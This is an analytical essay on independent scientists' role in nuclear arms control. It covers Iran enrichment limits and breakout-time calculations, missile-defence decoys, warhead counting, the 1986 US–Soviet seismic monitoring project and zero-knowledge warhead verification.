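
The US government, as well as foundations, funded some of this work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes American warheads, helped to pay for *A Win-Win Solution For Iran's Arak Reactor*, one of the Princeton group's best-known proposals. The US Energy Department's record for the paper lists the agency's non-proliferation research office as a sponsor, through a grant held by the University of Michigan.

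The group gave its paper to both the Iranian and American negotiators. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius traced a compromise then under discussion to the article. By the autumn the two sides had reached a basic understanding on changing the reactor, according to the Arms Control Association, which had published the article in its journal. The final agreement of July 2015 included the switch to enriched fuel and changes inside the reactor that would make it hard to switch back.

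### A cap on enriched uranium

Negotiators found enrichment much harder. In June 2014 Glaser, Mian and colleagues proposed a two-stage agreement in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*. Within days, David Albright's research group in Washington, the Institute for Science and International Security, objected in *Comments on the Princeton Group's Proposal on Iran* (2014) that the plan would let Iran build enough advanced centrifuges by 2021 to fuel a commercial power reactor, which it called a "massive enrichment capacity". The two groups disagreed about how much enrichment Iran should have rather than about the calculations.

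By the later stages of the talks, Iran would not accept fewer than about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges. The United States wanted at least a year's warning, which negotiators called the breakout time, if Iran abandoned the agreement and raced for a bomb. Whether 5,000 centrifuges would allow that much warning depended on the uranium Iran could feed into them.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A plant takes in a mass of uranium *F* (the feed) and divides it into a mass *P* of enriched product and a mass *W* of depleted waste. If *f*, *p* and *w* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, the work *S* is

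S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

where

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

No uranium disappears, so F = P + W. The uranium-235 must balance too, which gives F = P(p − w) / (f − w).

The IAEA assumes that a weapon needs 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Ahmad and colleagues assume that a first-generation centrifuge produces 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year and that the waste is 0.4 per cent uranium-235. On those assumptions, Iran would need about 8,000 kg of natural uranium and about 4,730 SWU for one weapon. Five thousand centrifuges produce 4,500 SWU a year, so they would take about twelve and a half months.

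Starting with low-enriched uranium greatly shortens the time needed to make weapons-grade uranium, because most of the effort goes into the early stages, when the plant has to handle tonnes of material to remove uranium-238. Reaching reactor grade takes about two-thirds of the work needed for weapons grade, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. Von Hippel and his Princeton colleague Alexander Glaser called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". In a September 2014 memorandum, they proposed to let Iran keep its centrifuges but limit how much low-enriched uranium it could keep as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.

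By the formula, one weapon takes about 1,190 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.5 per cent, close to von Hippel's figure of 1,200 kg. The agreement limited Iran to 300 kg, which contains about 200 kg of uranium and is a quarter of what a weapon needs. Iran would have to make the other three-quarters from natural uranium.

| Stock of low-enriched gas at the start | Work still needed for one weapon | Time with 5,000 centrifuges |
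|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 units | 12.6 months |
| 300 kg | 4,000 units | 10.7 months |
| 1,200 kg | 1,810 units | 4.8 months |

With an ample stock, Iran could therefore make enough for two or three weapons in a year. With 300 kg, the calculated breakout time is slightly less than the year the Americans wanted, but the formula omits the time Iran would need to reconnect its machines to produce weapons-grade uranium. The result also depends on the assumptions used. If the waste contained only 0.3 per cent uranium-235, Iran would need less natural uranium but more work, and the time without a stock would rise to about 14 months. Iran Watch, a website that tracks the programme, assumes less material for each weapon and calculates about 3,900 units. Nobody outside Iran could know the breakout time to the month, but the difference between five months and eleven is larger than these uncertainties.

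The negotiators settled on about 5,000 operating centrifuges for ten years and a 300 kg limit on enriched uranium for fifteen years. These terms let Iran keep the centrifuges it had refused to give up and gave the United States roughly the warning time it had asked for.

Critics attacked the approach before the agreement was complete. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2015), an American think tank, pointed out that a limit on the stock works only if Iran keeps shipping out or converting the uranium it makes. Iran could let the gas build up and claim that a conversion plant had broken down. It would have to install more machines to get round a low limit on centrifuges. The objection is sound, but the build-up would be slow. Five thousand centrifuges make about 150 kg of low-enriched gas a month, so the stock would take about six months to grow from 300 kg to 1,200 kg. Inspectors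 would see the stock pass the limit early on, and the six governments would then have to decide whether to act on a breach that Iran called an accident.

FPRI also doubted that a country would break out for a single bomb, since it would have to test one and keep others to deter an attack. That makes the real breakout time longer than the official one. Others objected that the real time could be shorter, because Iran might reconnect centrifuges that the agreement had put in storage, or keep secret ones that no inspector had counted. A limit on declared gas does not restrict a secret plant with its own supply.

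### Who deserves the credit, and what is left

Von Hippel does not know how much either paper mattered. When he later talked to people who had worked inside the negotiations, some were very surprised to hear that Princeton had been involved at all. They thought the changes to Arak had come from Argonne and China, and the limit on low-enriched uranium from Oak Ridge, another government laboratory. Von Hippel accepts that they may be right and that several groups may have had the same ideas. The Algerian case makes this quite likely for Arak, since both Argonne and China already knew the solution.

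Von Hippel has a slightly stronger claim to credit for the uranium limit. In February 2015 Ernest Moniz, the US Secretary of Energy, invited him and several other outside experts to assess an Oak Ridge plan for rearranging the pipes between centrifuges so that Iran would need longer to convert them to weapons work. The plan did not become part of the agreement. Von Hippel concluded that Oak Ridge was working on much more complicated schemes than his, but he could not tell from one meeting what else the laboratory had proposed. The outsiders' surest contribution was to give both sides a worked-out option that neither government had to put forward as its own.

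The UN Security Council unanimously approved the agreement on 20 July 2015 (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, *Building on the Iran Deal*, 2015). President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Since April 2021 Iran has stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, reaching that level takes more than 90 per cent of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade. By the formula above, 5,000 of the old centrifuges could finish enriching enough of it for one weapon in about ten days.

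In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, or visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Princeton group's calculations were sound, but a later president did not keep the bargain, and in practice nothing remains of the limits the group helped to work out.

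### Testing an official death toll

The Office of Technology Assessment's panel was able to challenge Schlesinger's figure of 15,000 to 25,000 deaths from a limited Soviet strike without building a rival model. It showed that the Pentagon's assumptions could not all be true, because explosions high enough to spare the population would also have spared the silos. When the Pentagon's own analysts used more realistic assumptions, they estimated up to 18 million deaths. In the worst case, von Hippel and Kurokawa report, lethal fallout reached beyond Chicago.

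Von Hippel mentions no foundation in his account of the review, which Congress's own agency ran. The review discredited the number but did not stop the MX missile that Schlesinger was promoting. The Air Force had wanted 200 and deployed 50, starting in 1986. Deployment took so long mainly because the Air Force itself was warning that increasingly accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the silos where it planned to put the MX.

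### Decoys against missile defence

In 2000 President Clinton had to decide whether to start building a national missile defence. The system was meant to stop up to a few tens of missiles from a country such as North Korea by steering interceptors into the warheads above the atmosphere. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a security programme at MIT assembled eleven physicists and engineers, among them Garwin, Gottfried and Postol, to work out whether the system could do this. Seven foundations, including MacArthur, Carnegie, Ford and W. Alton Jones, helped pay for the two organisations' work on the study.

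*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) used only published information and made assumptions that favoured the defence. It analysed the complete system planned for 2010 or later instead of the smaller first phase, and assumed that every part worked as well as the laws of physics allow. It assumed that the attacker had only the skills that the government's own case for the system required, namely the ability to build a long-range missile and a nuclear or biological warhead for it. US intelligence agencies had said in 1999 that countries with these skills could develop countermeasures by the time they tested their missiles.

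The study examined three countermeasures in detail. An attacker with a biological weapon could divide it among 100 or more small bomblets and release them soon after the missile's engines stopped, which would give the defence too many targets. An attacker with a nuclear weapon could put the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and release it with dozens of empty ones. Without air resistance, light and heavy balloons follow the same path, and small differences in shape and coating would stop radars and heat sensors from picking out the one with the warhead. The attacker could also surround the warhead with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen to 77 degrees above absolute zero. A surface that cold gives off about 1/230 as much heat as one at room temperature. Radar would still detect the warhead, but the interceptor's heat sensor would detect it too late for the interceptor to steer into it.

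Pentagon officials answered critics of the system in hearings and briefings that June and conceded part of the argument. Jacques Gansler, the official in charge of buying weapons, called decoys the "obvious weakness" of intercepting missiles in mid-flight, according to the transcript in International Information Programs' *Pentagon Special Briefing on NMD Technology, Mission* (2000). He said that the first version only had to deal with simple threats and that the Pentagon would add better sensors as decoys improved. If the system could not tell a decoy from a warhead, it would shoot at both. That works against one or two decoys, but four missiles with 30 balloons each would present 120 targets to a system with at most 100 interceptors.

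*Pentagon Defends NMD Plans Amid Growing Skepticism* (Boese, 2000) reports that Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the National Missile Defense (NMD) programme, thought an attacker would probably use no decoys at all because they were difficult to develop. He also complained that he could not explain how the system would defeat decoys, since the details were secret. Outsiders therefore had no way to check whether it would, and he could not use the details to persuade them.

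Lisbeth Gronlund, a co-author of the study, rejected the argument that a country such as North Korea could not test countermeasures well enough to trust them. In *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, Gronlund (2000) pointed out that engineers could test them on the ground or from aircraft, and that the United States had declared a North Korean missile operational after a single flight. If one test was enough for the Pentagon to consider the missile a threat, it could hardly require many more before considering the countermeasures a threat too.

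Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile-defence engineer, made a more careful criticism. He and a small team checked some of the main calculations and found them correct, but he argued that the assumptions favoured the attacker, who could keep inventing countermeasures while the defence did not adapt. He suggested, for example, that a small radar on the interceptor could find a cooled warhead. Dietz, Fetter and colleagues (2000), in *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"*, replied that new defence hardware takes years to develop and test in public view, while an attacker can prepare its response in secret. They were right about the timing, but Rubin was right that building the balloons is harder than describing them, and they could not show whether North Korea would actually do it.

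On 1 September 2000 Clinton declined to authorise deployment. He mentioned unresolved questions about countermeasures, but the system had also failed two of its three intercept tests, and many former officials and experts had urged him to wait. The next president, George W. Bush, deployed it.

The technical objection still stands 25 years later. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), by a study group chaired by the physicist Frederick Lamb, examined the problem again. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, it concluded that nobody can expect the existing system to be reliable within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The two studies are not fully independent, since Steve Fetter worked on both and one of Lamb's co-chairs, Laura Grego, was affiliated with the union. In May 2025, three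 months after the physicists reported, President Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome, at a cost of $175 billion, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*.

### Counting warheads from public sources

The Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each country has, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* publishes the results. The Federation does not usually propose a policy. For the United States and Russia, the analysts start from official statements and the numbers that the two governments have exchanged under treaties. For more secretive countries, they count missile launchers, submarines and bomber bases in commercial satellite images and estimate how many warheads each could carry. A country's stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium sets an upper limit on how many warheads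 it can have.

In 2010 the US government disclosed that its military stockpile had contained 5,113 warheads in September 2009, which gave the federation's analysts a rare chance to check their work. They had estimated 5,200, an error of less than 2 per cent. The American stockpile is the easiest to estimate, however, because US budgets and documents reveal so much. In 2021 the analysts found a field of about 110 missile silos under construction near Hami in western China, soon after other researchers had found a similar one near Yumen. The Pentagon later described the new silo fields in its own reports. But silos are much easier to count than warheads, and China could leave some silos empty.

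The estimates, which the Ploughshares Fund and others have paid for, give journalists and diplomats numbers they can quote without a security clearance. Governments can also use them to discuss each other's forces without revealing their own secrets.

### The International Panel on Fissile Materials

An American physicist has limited influence in Tokyo or Seoul, and may not be able to read the important documents there. The Princeton group therefore set up the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which began work in 2006 with von Hippel as a founding co-chair. Its members are independent experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons. They estimate national stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and propose ways to reduce them and stop further production.

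Analysts estimate a reactor's power and how many days it has operated, then calculate how much plutonium it has made, much like the Arak calculation in reverse. Ahmad and colleagues cite the panel's 2010 report for the history of Israel's Dimona reactor, which was originally rated at 26 megawatts. Israel is believed to have raised that to at least 70. Over the same number of days, the reactor would make about 2.7 times as much plutonium at 70 megawatts as at 26, so an error in the power estimate leads directly to an error in the estimated number of possible bombs.

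Members can also make a case to their own governments in ways that foreigners cannot. Masafumi Takubo, Japan's leading independent expert on nuclear issues, joined in about 2011 after working for many years in the Japanese anti-nuclear movement. Two years earlier, he had helped persuade Japan's foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, to overrule officials who were lobbying the Obama administration to keep a nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines. Von Hippel credits Okada's intervention for the American decision to scrap the missile.

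The MacArthur Foundation paid for the workshop that planned the panel and then supported the panel for its first five years. Its funding sustained a standing group whose members could compare methods across countries and keep their estimates up to date, which a single study cannot do. The panel has no inspection rights, so its figures for the most secretive countries still depend on satellite images, leaks and assumptions about how often reactors have run.

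## Testing verification before governments agreed to it

In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments about 200 km from the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They came under a private agreement, rather than a treaty, between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation. Both wanted to show that outsiders could verify compliance with a ban on nuclear tests, which the Reagan administration said was impossible.

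Governments had argued about verification for decades. In 1962 President Kennedy insisted on at least five or six inspections a year of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three. The treaty they signed in 1963 therefore banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A second treaty, in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Senate had not ratified it.

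In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration wanted to test new warheads and refused. Officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests. American opponents of a ban warned that the Soviets could hide a test by setting it off during an earthquake or muffling it in a huge cavern. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, by the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), reports that opponents claimed a cavern could weaken the seismic signal 300-fold, and calls this an exaggeration.

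### An agreement in Moscow

Several people thought of private monitoring at about the same time. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, told a conference in Copenhagen that scientists should set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and ask people who feared nuclear war to pay for it. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, was trying to count secret American tests and thought of placing seismometers around the Nevada test site. Cochran (2026) recalls in *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History* that he realised nobody would fund monitoring of only the United States, and that a colleague suggested monitoring the Soviet Union as well.

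Von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, knew both men. He and Velikhov organised a workshop in Moscow in May 1986 and invited three possible partners. An international group of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States also stopped testing. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey was interested, but the administration would not have let his agency join. That left NRDC, which had no seismologists. Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado, who had come with the parliamentarians, offered to recruit some. Cochran had brought NRDC's chairman, the lawyer Adrian DeWind, who could commit the organisation on the spot. On 28 May DeWind and Velikhov agreed to set up three stations around each country's test site.

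Velikhov wanted the Americans back within about a month. Archambeau turned to Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, who put together a team, and seismologists from the University of Nevada joined them. They reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, but Velikhov was in hospital and they had no permission to travel to Kazakhstan. Cochran agreed to a memorandum accepting that the project did not need to record nuclear tests. The team then opened its first station, at Karkaralinsk, on 9 July, and two more by the end of August.

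The Soviet leadership had still not fully approved the project. When Gorbachev raised it with the Politburo, hardliners objected to letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities while the United States offered nothing in return. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they drop the idea. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied that the foreigners were already there.

### How seismometers detect and measure a test

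An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compression waves, the first to reach a seismometer. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger shear and surface waves. Seismologists compare the strengths of these waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also work out the tremor's location and depth, since nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres underground.

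Recording at higher frequencies also makes explosions easier to detect. In September 1979 a Norwegian array of seismometers recorded a magnitude-5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands at almost the same time as a half-kiloton explosion at the Kazakh test site, 4,000 km away. The earthquake hid the explosion between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles a second, but it was much weaker between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles a second, where the explosion stood out clearly. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev this record in July 1986. Von Hippel (2013) describes the explosion as 500 tons of chemical explosive, while von Hippel and colleagues describe it as a small nuclear test.

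The Americans wanted stations close to the test site because high-frequency waves fade with distance. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, away from surface noise, and recorders that would sample the signal 250 times a second. NRDC expected the permanent instruments to detect explosions of only a few tons.

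Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, which rises with the logarithm of the yield. For large tests at the Kazakh site, a widely used formula is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 · log₁₀(Y)

where *m* is the magnitude of the compression waves and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A test at the 150-kiloton limit therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08. The rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the waves, and a common formula for tests there is

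m = 3.92 + 0.81 · log₁₀(Y)

A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 6.08 at the Soviet test site but only 5.68 in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of magnitude 6.08 would calculate a yield of about 460 kilotons, three times the 150-kiloton limit. Correcting for half the difference between the sites would still give about 260 kilotons.

Estimates of Soviet test yields mattered politically because the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviets of breaking the 150-kiloton limit. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) argued that the government's correction for the difference in rock between the Nevada and Kazakhstan test sites was too small, and that a better correction eliminated the evidence of cheating. The project's new seismic stations could help measure the correction without recording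 any Soviet tests, because seismic waves lose as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. The project's early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

### Shutdowns, visas and three chemical explosions

Gorbachev allowed testing to resume in February 1987. Before each test, a military official flew to every station, had the instruments switched off and sealed them. The Americans had trouble getting back to restart them, and in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the stations were there to detect secret tests and the Soviets now had to warn NRDC about the others. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but under a real treaty a country could use the shutdown for one test to hide another from the same stations.

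The American government would not let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a system it wanted the Soviets to accept for checking the 150-kiloton limit. CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole near the bomb to measure the speed of the shock wave, from which analysts calculate the yield. The Soviets refused, so their seismologists had to choose the Nevada sites from California, using slides, maps and rock samples. They did not reach Nevada until 1988. Von Hippel considers the stations there largely symbolic, since universities already ran seismometers nearby and published the data, but the stations allowed Velikhov to tell Soviet conservatives that both countries were opening up.

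In the first week of September 1987, 14 American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three chemical explosions near the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. They wanted to measure how sensitive the seismic stations were, see how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes, according to *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1989). In *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel remembers a ten-ton charge.

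If a cavern did weaken the seismic signal 300-fold, a three-kiloton test inside it would look about as large as ten tons of explosive in solid rock. Stations that could detect ten tons could therefore catch quite a small muffled test, at least near a known test site. Watching the whole Soviet Union would take many more stations. Archambeau and two colleagues had estimated that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the country, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if the Soviets tested in caverns.

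### Who paid for the seismic project

NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the project's first-year costs at $2.4 million, 16 times the $150,000 a year that the Princeton group received under its 1987 MacArthur grant. Scripps ordered more than $600,000 worth of permanent instruments and lent most of the portable ones. The full cost was higher because the Soviets built the vaults, boreholes and power lines at their own stations. By 1992 the project had run for four years, and NRDC said only that it had cost several million dollars.

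Cochran said in 1987 that NRDC had raised about $1 million in three weeks. In 2026 he recalled leaving a meeting of funders in New York with half a million dollars from each of three foundations. Berger and colleagues name the main funders as MacArthur, Carnegie, Ploughshares, W. Alton Jones, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, the Columbia Foundation and an anonymous donor. The speed mattered more than the exact sum, because if the foundations had taken the usual months to consider a proposal, the Politburo would have discussed the project before the seismologists arrived.

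An earlier Ford Foundation grant had also helped by paying for work on reference books about the American nuclear arsenal. Cochran and the researcher William Arkin began compiling them in the early 1980s because Cochran thought nobody would listen to an environmentalist about nuclear weapons. This work gave NRDC a reputation in the field before it sought seismometers. The US Air Force later took over funding the monitoring project, and a consortium of American universities used government money to build about ten stations across the former Soviet Union.

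### A warhead in the Black Sea

After the Soviet visit to Nevada, Velikhov and Cochran looked for another demonstration. They chose one that addressed a dispute in the negotiations over START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviets wanted the treaty to cover nuclear-armed cruise missiles on ships, because American ones could reach Moscow from European waters. American negotiators replied that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one.

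A Soviet institute director had earlier claimed that he could detect warheads from kilometres away. Velikhov passed the claim on without checking it, and Gorbachev announced it as a solution. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet space research institute, thought the claim was nonsense and proposed that Soviet scientists and the Federation of American Scientists work out together what detectors could do.

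Plutonium-240, which is present in small amounts in nearly all modern warheads, releases neutrons when some of its atoms split on their own. The neutrons pass through metal fairly easily, but they spread in all directions, so the number reaching a detector falls with the square of the distance. A detector one kilometre from a warhead would receive less than a thousandth of the neutrons it would at 30 metres, even if the air absorbed none.

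On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested detectors on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser with one nuclear-armed cruise missile in a launch tube. A team led by Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland placed a cooled germanium detector on the tube, directly above the warhead, and measured the warhead's gamma rays for tens of minutes. Soviet physicists flew a neutron detector past the ship by helicopter and detected the warhead from up to 70 metres away. At 30 metres the signal was eight standard deviations above the background, too strong to be chance.

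The conditions were easy because everyone knew which ship carried the warhead and the Soviet teams had rehearsed for days. The measurements applied to launchers on deck and gave little information about missiles deep inside a ship or on a submarine. Cochran now says he knew that such measurements could not verify a limit, but saw a chance to do some experiments. START did not cover the missiles. Instead, the two countries made a political commitment to deploy no more than 880 each and to exchange their numbers every year. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, both presidents ordered nuclear cruise missiles off their ships and submarines and into storage.

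The gamma-ray measurement also revealed more about the warhead than verification required. Yulii Khariton, who ran the laboratory that designed the first Soviet bombs, had objected that Americans might work out the warhead's design from it. Weapon designers at Livermore then calculated the gamma rays that every design they could think of would emit, and found one that matched quite well. Von Hippel doubts that this harmed Soviet security, but few governments would accept the risk in routine inspections.

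Cochran spent about $100,000 on equipment for the experiment. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* credits the foundation with funding a visit by American scientists to a Soviet warship, and quotes John Holdren, then a member of its board, as doubting that anyone else would have paid. Holdren had gone to Moscow with von Hippel in 1983, so he was hardly a neutral witness. The foundation's account also dates the visit to 1987 and says the scientists were measuring possible weapons tests.

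### How to verify that a country has dismantled its warheads

The *Slava* measurements grew out of a larger study that the Federation of American Scientists and Velikhov's committee of Soviet scientists began in 1987. Von Hippel's interest increased in 1988, when he attended a Senate hearing on the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles but not their warheads. An official told the senators that nobody could verify a warhead's destruction without seeing its design. Von Hippel thought physicists could find a way, and in 1990 the joint group published a book that proposed one.

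In testimony to the Senate, Cochran and Paine (1992) described how a verified programme of warhead destruction might begin. The two countries would exchange the numbers, locations and serial numbers of their warheads, and declare their total stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Inspectors would then record a "fingerprint" of each warhead due for destruction, or of its sealed container, so that nobody could later substitute something else.

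The US Energy Department examined the joint group's approach on orders from Congress. It did not refute the approach, but questioned the value of watching the Soviets dismantle warheads when nobody knew how many they had. Fetter's work for the study offered a partial answer. The neutrons that make plutonium in a reactor also alter trace elements in its graphite. Inspectors can measure those changes to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made over its lifetime, then compare the estimate with the amount the country has declared. An American government laboratory has confirmed that Fetter's technique works, but no arms control agreement uses it yet.

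The federation and NRDC also organised workshops with Soviet officials and weapons scientists. At one in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. He proposed that the Soviets dilute highly enriched uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel, and the two governments adopted the idea. From 1993 to 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. Von Hippel and Kurokawa give Neff most of the credit, but he met Mikhailov because the outside groups had brought them both to the workshop.

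At the next workshop, in Moscow and Kyiv, NRDC tried to start verified dismantlement with the warheads that Ukraine was returning to Russia. Military officials refused to take part unless the United States accepted similar checks, and the US government did not want Russians inspecting its warheads.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Princeton researchers later tried to remove the main technical objection to such checks. In 2014 Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge inspection, which proves a statement true without revealing anything else. Their method shows that two warheads are the same while keeping their shape and contents secret. AI verification specialists are now pursuing a similar aim for checks on AI chips.

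In a simple analogy, a host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. He secretly puts enough marbles in each of two buckets that adding a cup's contents will bring it to 100. The inspector chooses which cup goes into which bucket, then counts. If both buckets hold 100, the inspector knows that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held.

In the warhead version, a beam of high-energy neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors. Dense material stops more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a rough picture of the design. To hide the design, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture. If the warhead is genuine, the beam fills in the negative and every detector ends up with about the same count. If the host has removed or replaced material, part of a picture appears, so cheating risks revealing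 design information.

The host could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors for a genuine warhead and another for a fake. But the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on which object, and so has an even chance of catching the fraud each time. A host who tried this five times would have only about a 3 per cent chance of never being caught.

Both sides still need a genuine warhead for comparison. The inspector could pick one at random from missiles on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm those with fakes. The inspector also has to trust the detectors, so the Princeton team used a gel containing droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. This leaves no electronics for either side to tamper with. In 2016 Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and a colleague tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. The system detected changes to a pattern,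 while matching patterns left no image. No one has used the method to inspect a warhead under a treaty.

The disarmament group Global Zero and the US State and Energy Departments helped pay for the 2014 work. Bruce Blair, a co-founder of Global Zero, had joined the Princeton program the year before. As with the Arak proposal, some of the money came from the government whose weapons policy the researchers studied.

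### How much the experiments changed

Almost everyone who has described the influence of these projects either took part in them or paid for them. Von Hippel says the seismic project had a "huge impact" on Congress, and the timing gives his claim some support. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Paine worked at the time for Edward Markey, the congressman who sponsored the measure. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, he recalls setting up a display about the project just outside the chamber, where members passed it on their way to vote. NRDC believed the project had helped win over moderates such as Les Aspin.

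But Paine had also been the legislative strategist of the nuclear freeze movement, which had drawn about a million people to New York's Central Park in 1982 and had already won a vote in the House. He designed the cut-off to bind the United States only if the Soviets also held back, so opponents could not easily call it unilateral disarmament. The campaign already had members of Congress, organisers and a bill when the seismologists gave it good, timely evidence. The House later dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate.

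Congress did not force a halt to testing until October 1992. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test two years earlier and had since dissolved. President George H. W. Bush signed the halt into law shortly before an election, as part of a bill he did not want to veto. These circumstances probably contributed more to the halt than the three seismic stations did.

The project also contributed less technically than its fame suggests, because the Norwegian array could already detect a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan. It was politically new because the Soviets had let Americans in. Paine thinks American officials had demanded monitoring inside the Soviet Union partly because they expected Moscow to refuse. After July 1986, they could no longer count on a refusal.

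Gorbachev had stopped testing almost a year before the Americans arrived, and he let testing resume while they were still there. The project therefore did not cause the moratorium or make it last, but it may have helped Gorbachev's advisers in their arguments with the military and the Politburo. In an interview with the peace researcher Metta Spencer (*von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, 1995), von Hippel said that people in Moscow were using Westerners to get their own ideas "into the system". The reformers often had the ideas already, but foreign scientists gave them a legitimacy that they lacked at home. When von Hippel briefed Gorbachev in July 1986, *Pravda* reported the meeting on its front page the next day. Cochran likewise says that Velikhov used NRDC to promote glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. The outsiders still mattered, because their presence allowed Velikhov to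 tell Gorbachev that they were "already there".

Official negotiations settled the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 American and Soviet weapons scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Paine thinks the Reagan administration was trying to take verification away from the outside groups, and even sees the experiment as collusion between two weapons establishments that wanted to keep testing. Von Hippel gives it more credit, because it resolved the accusation of cheating and the Senate finally ratified the 1974 treaty. Paine says that seismometers proved more accurate than the cable method the administration had insisted on. Cochran has heard the same from seismologists but is not certain. If the seismometers were more accurate, the outsiders were right on the technical question, but the Senate acted only after the government had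 made its own measurements.

The United States signed a complete test ban in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. When von Hippel asked Pete Domenici, a Republican senator, why his whole party had opposed it, Domenici said that the majority leader had made it a matter of party discipline, which better seismometers would not have changed. The treaty is not in force because the United States and eight other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Even so, the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992, and von Hippel and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with the ban since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small secret tests. The three physicists say the administrations have offered no evidence about Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence about China.

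## How the analysis reached Congress and the public, and whether it stayed independent

Few members of Congress read physics papers, and in the early 1980s von Hippel did not know how to get a meeting with a member. Activists in the nuclear freeze movement knew how to get these meetings and took him along as their expert. Von Hippel and Kurokawa call this a powerful combination. A representative has a political reason to see ten constituents who have come to Washington, and the physicist they bring can answer the technical questions.

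The Coalition for Peace Action began in Princeton during the nuclear freeze campaign and now has chapters in much of New Jersey and around Philadelphia. It has taken physicists to brief Congress for about 40 years, and they now mostly meet with staff. The coalition's members also learn from the briefings and later make the technical points themselves.

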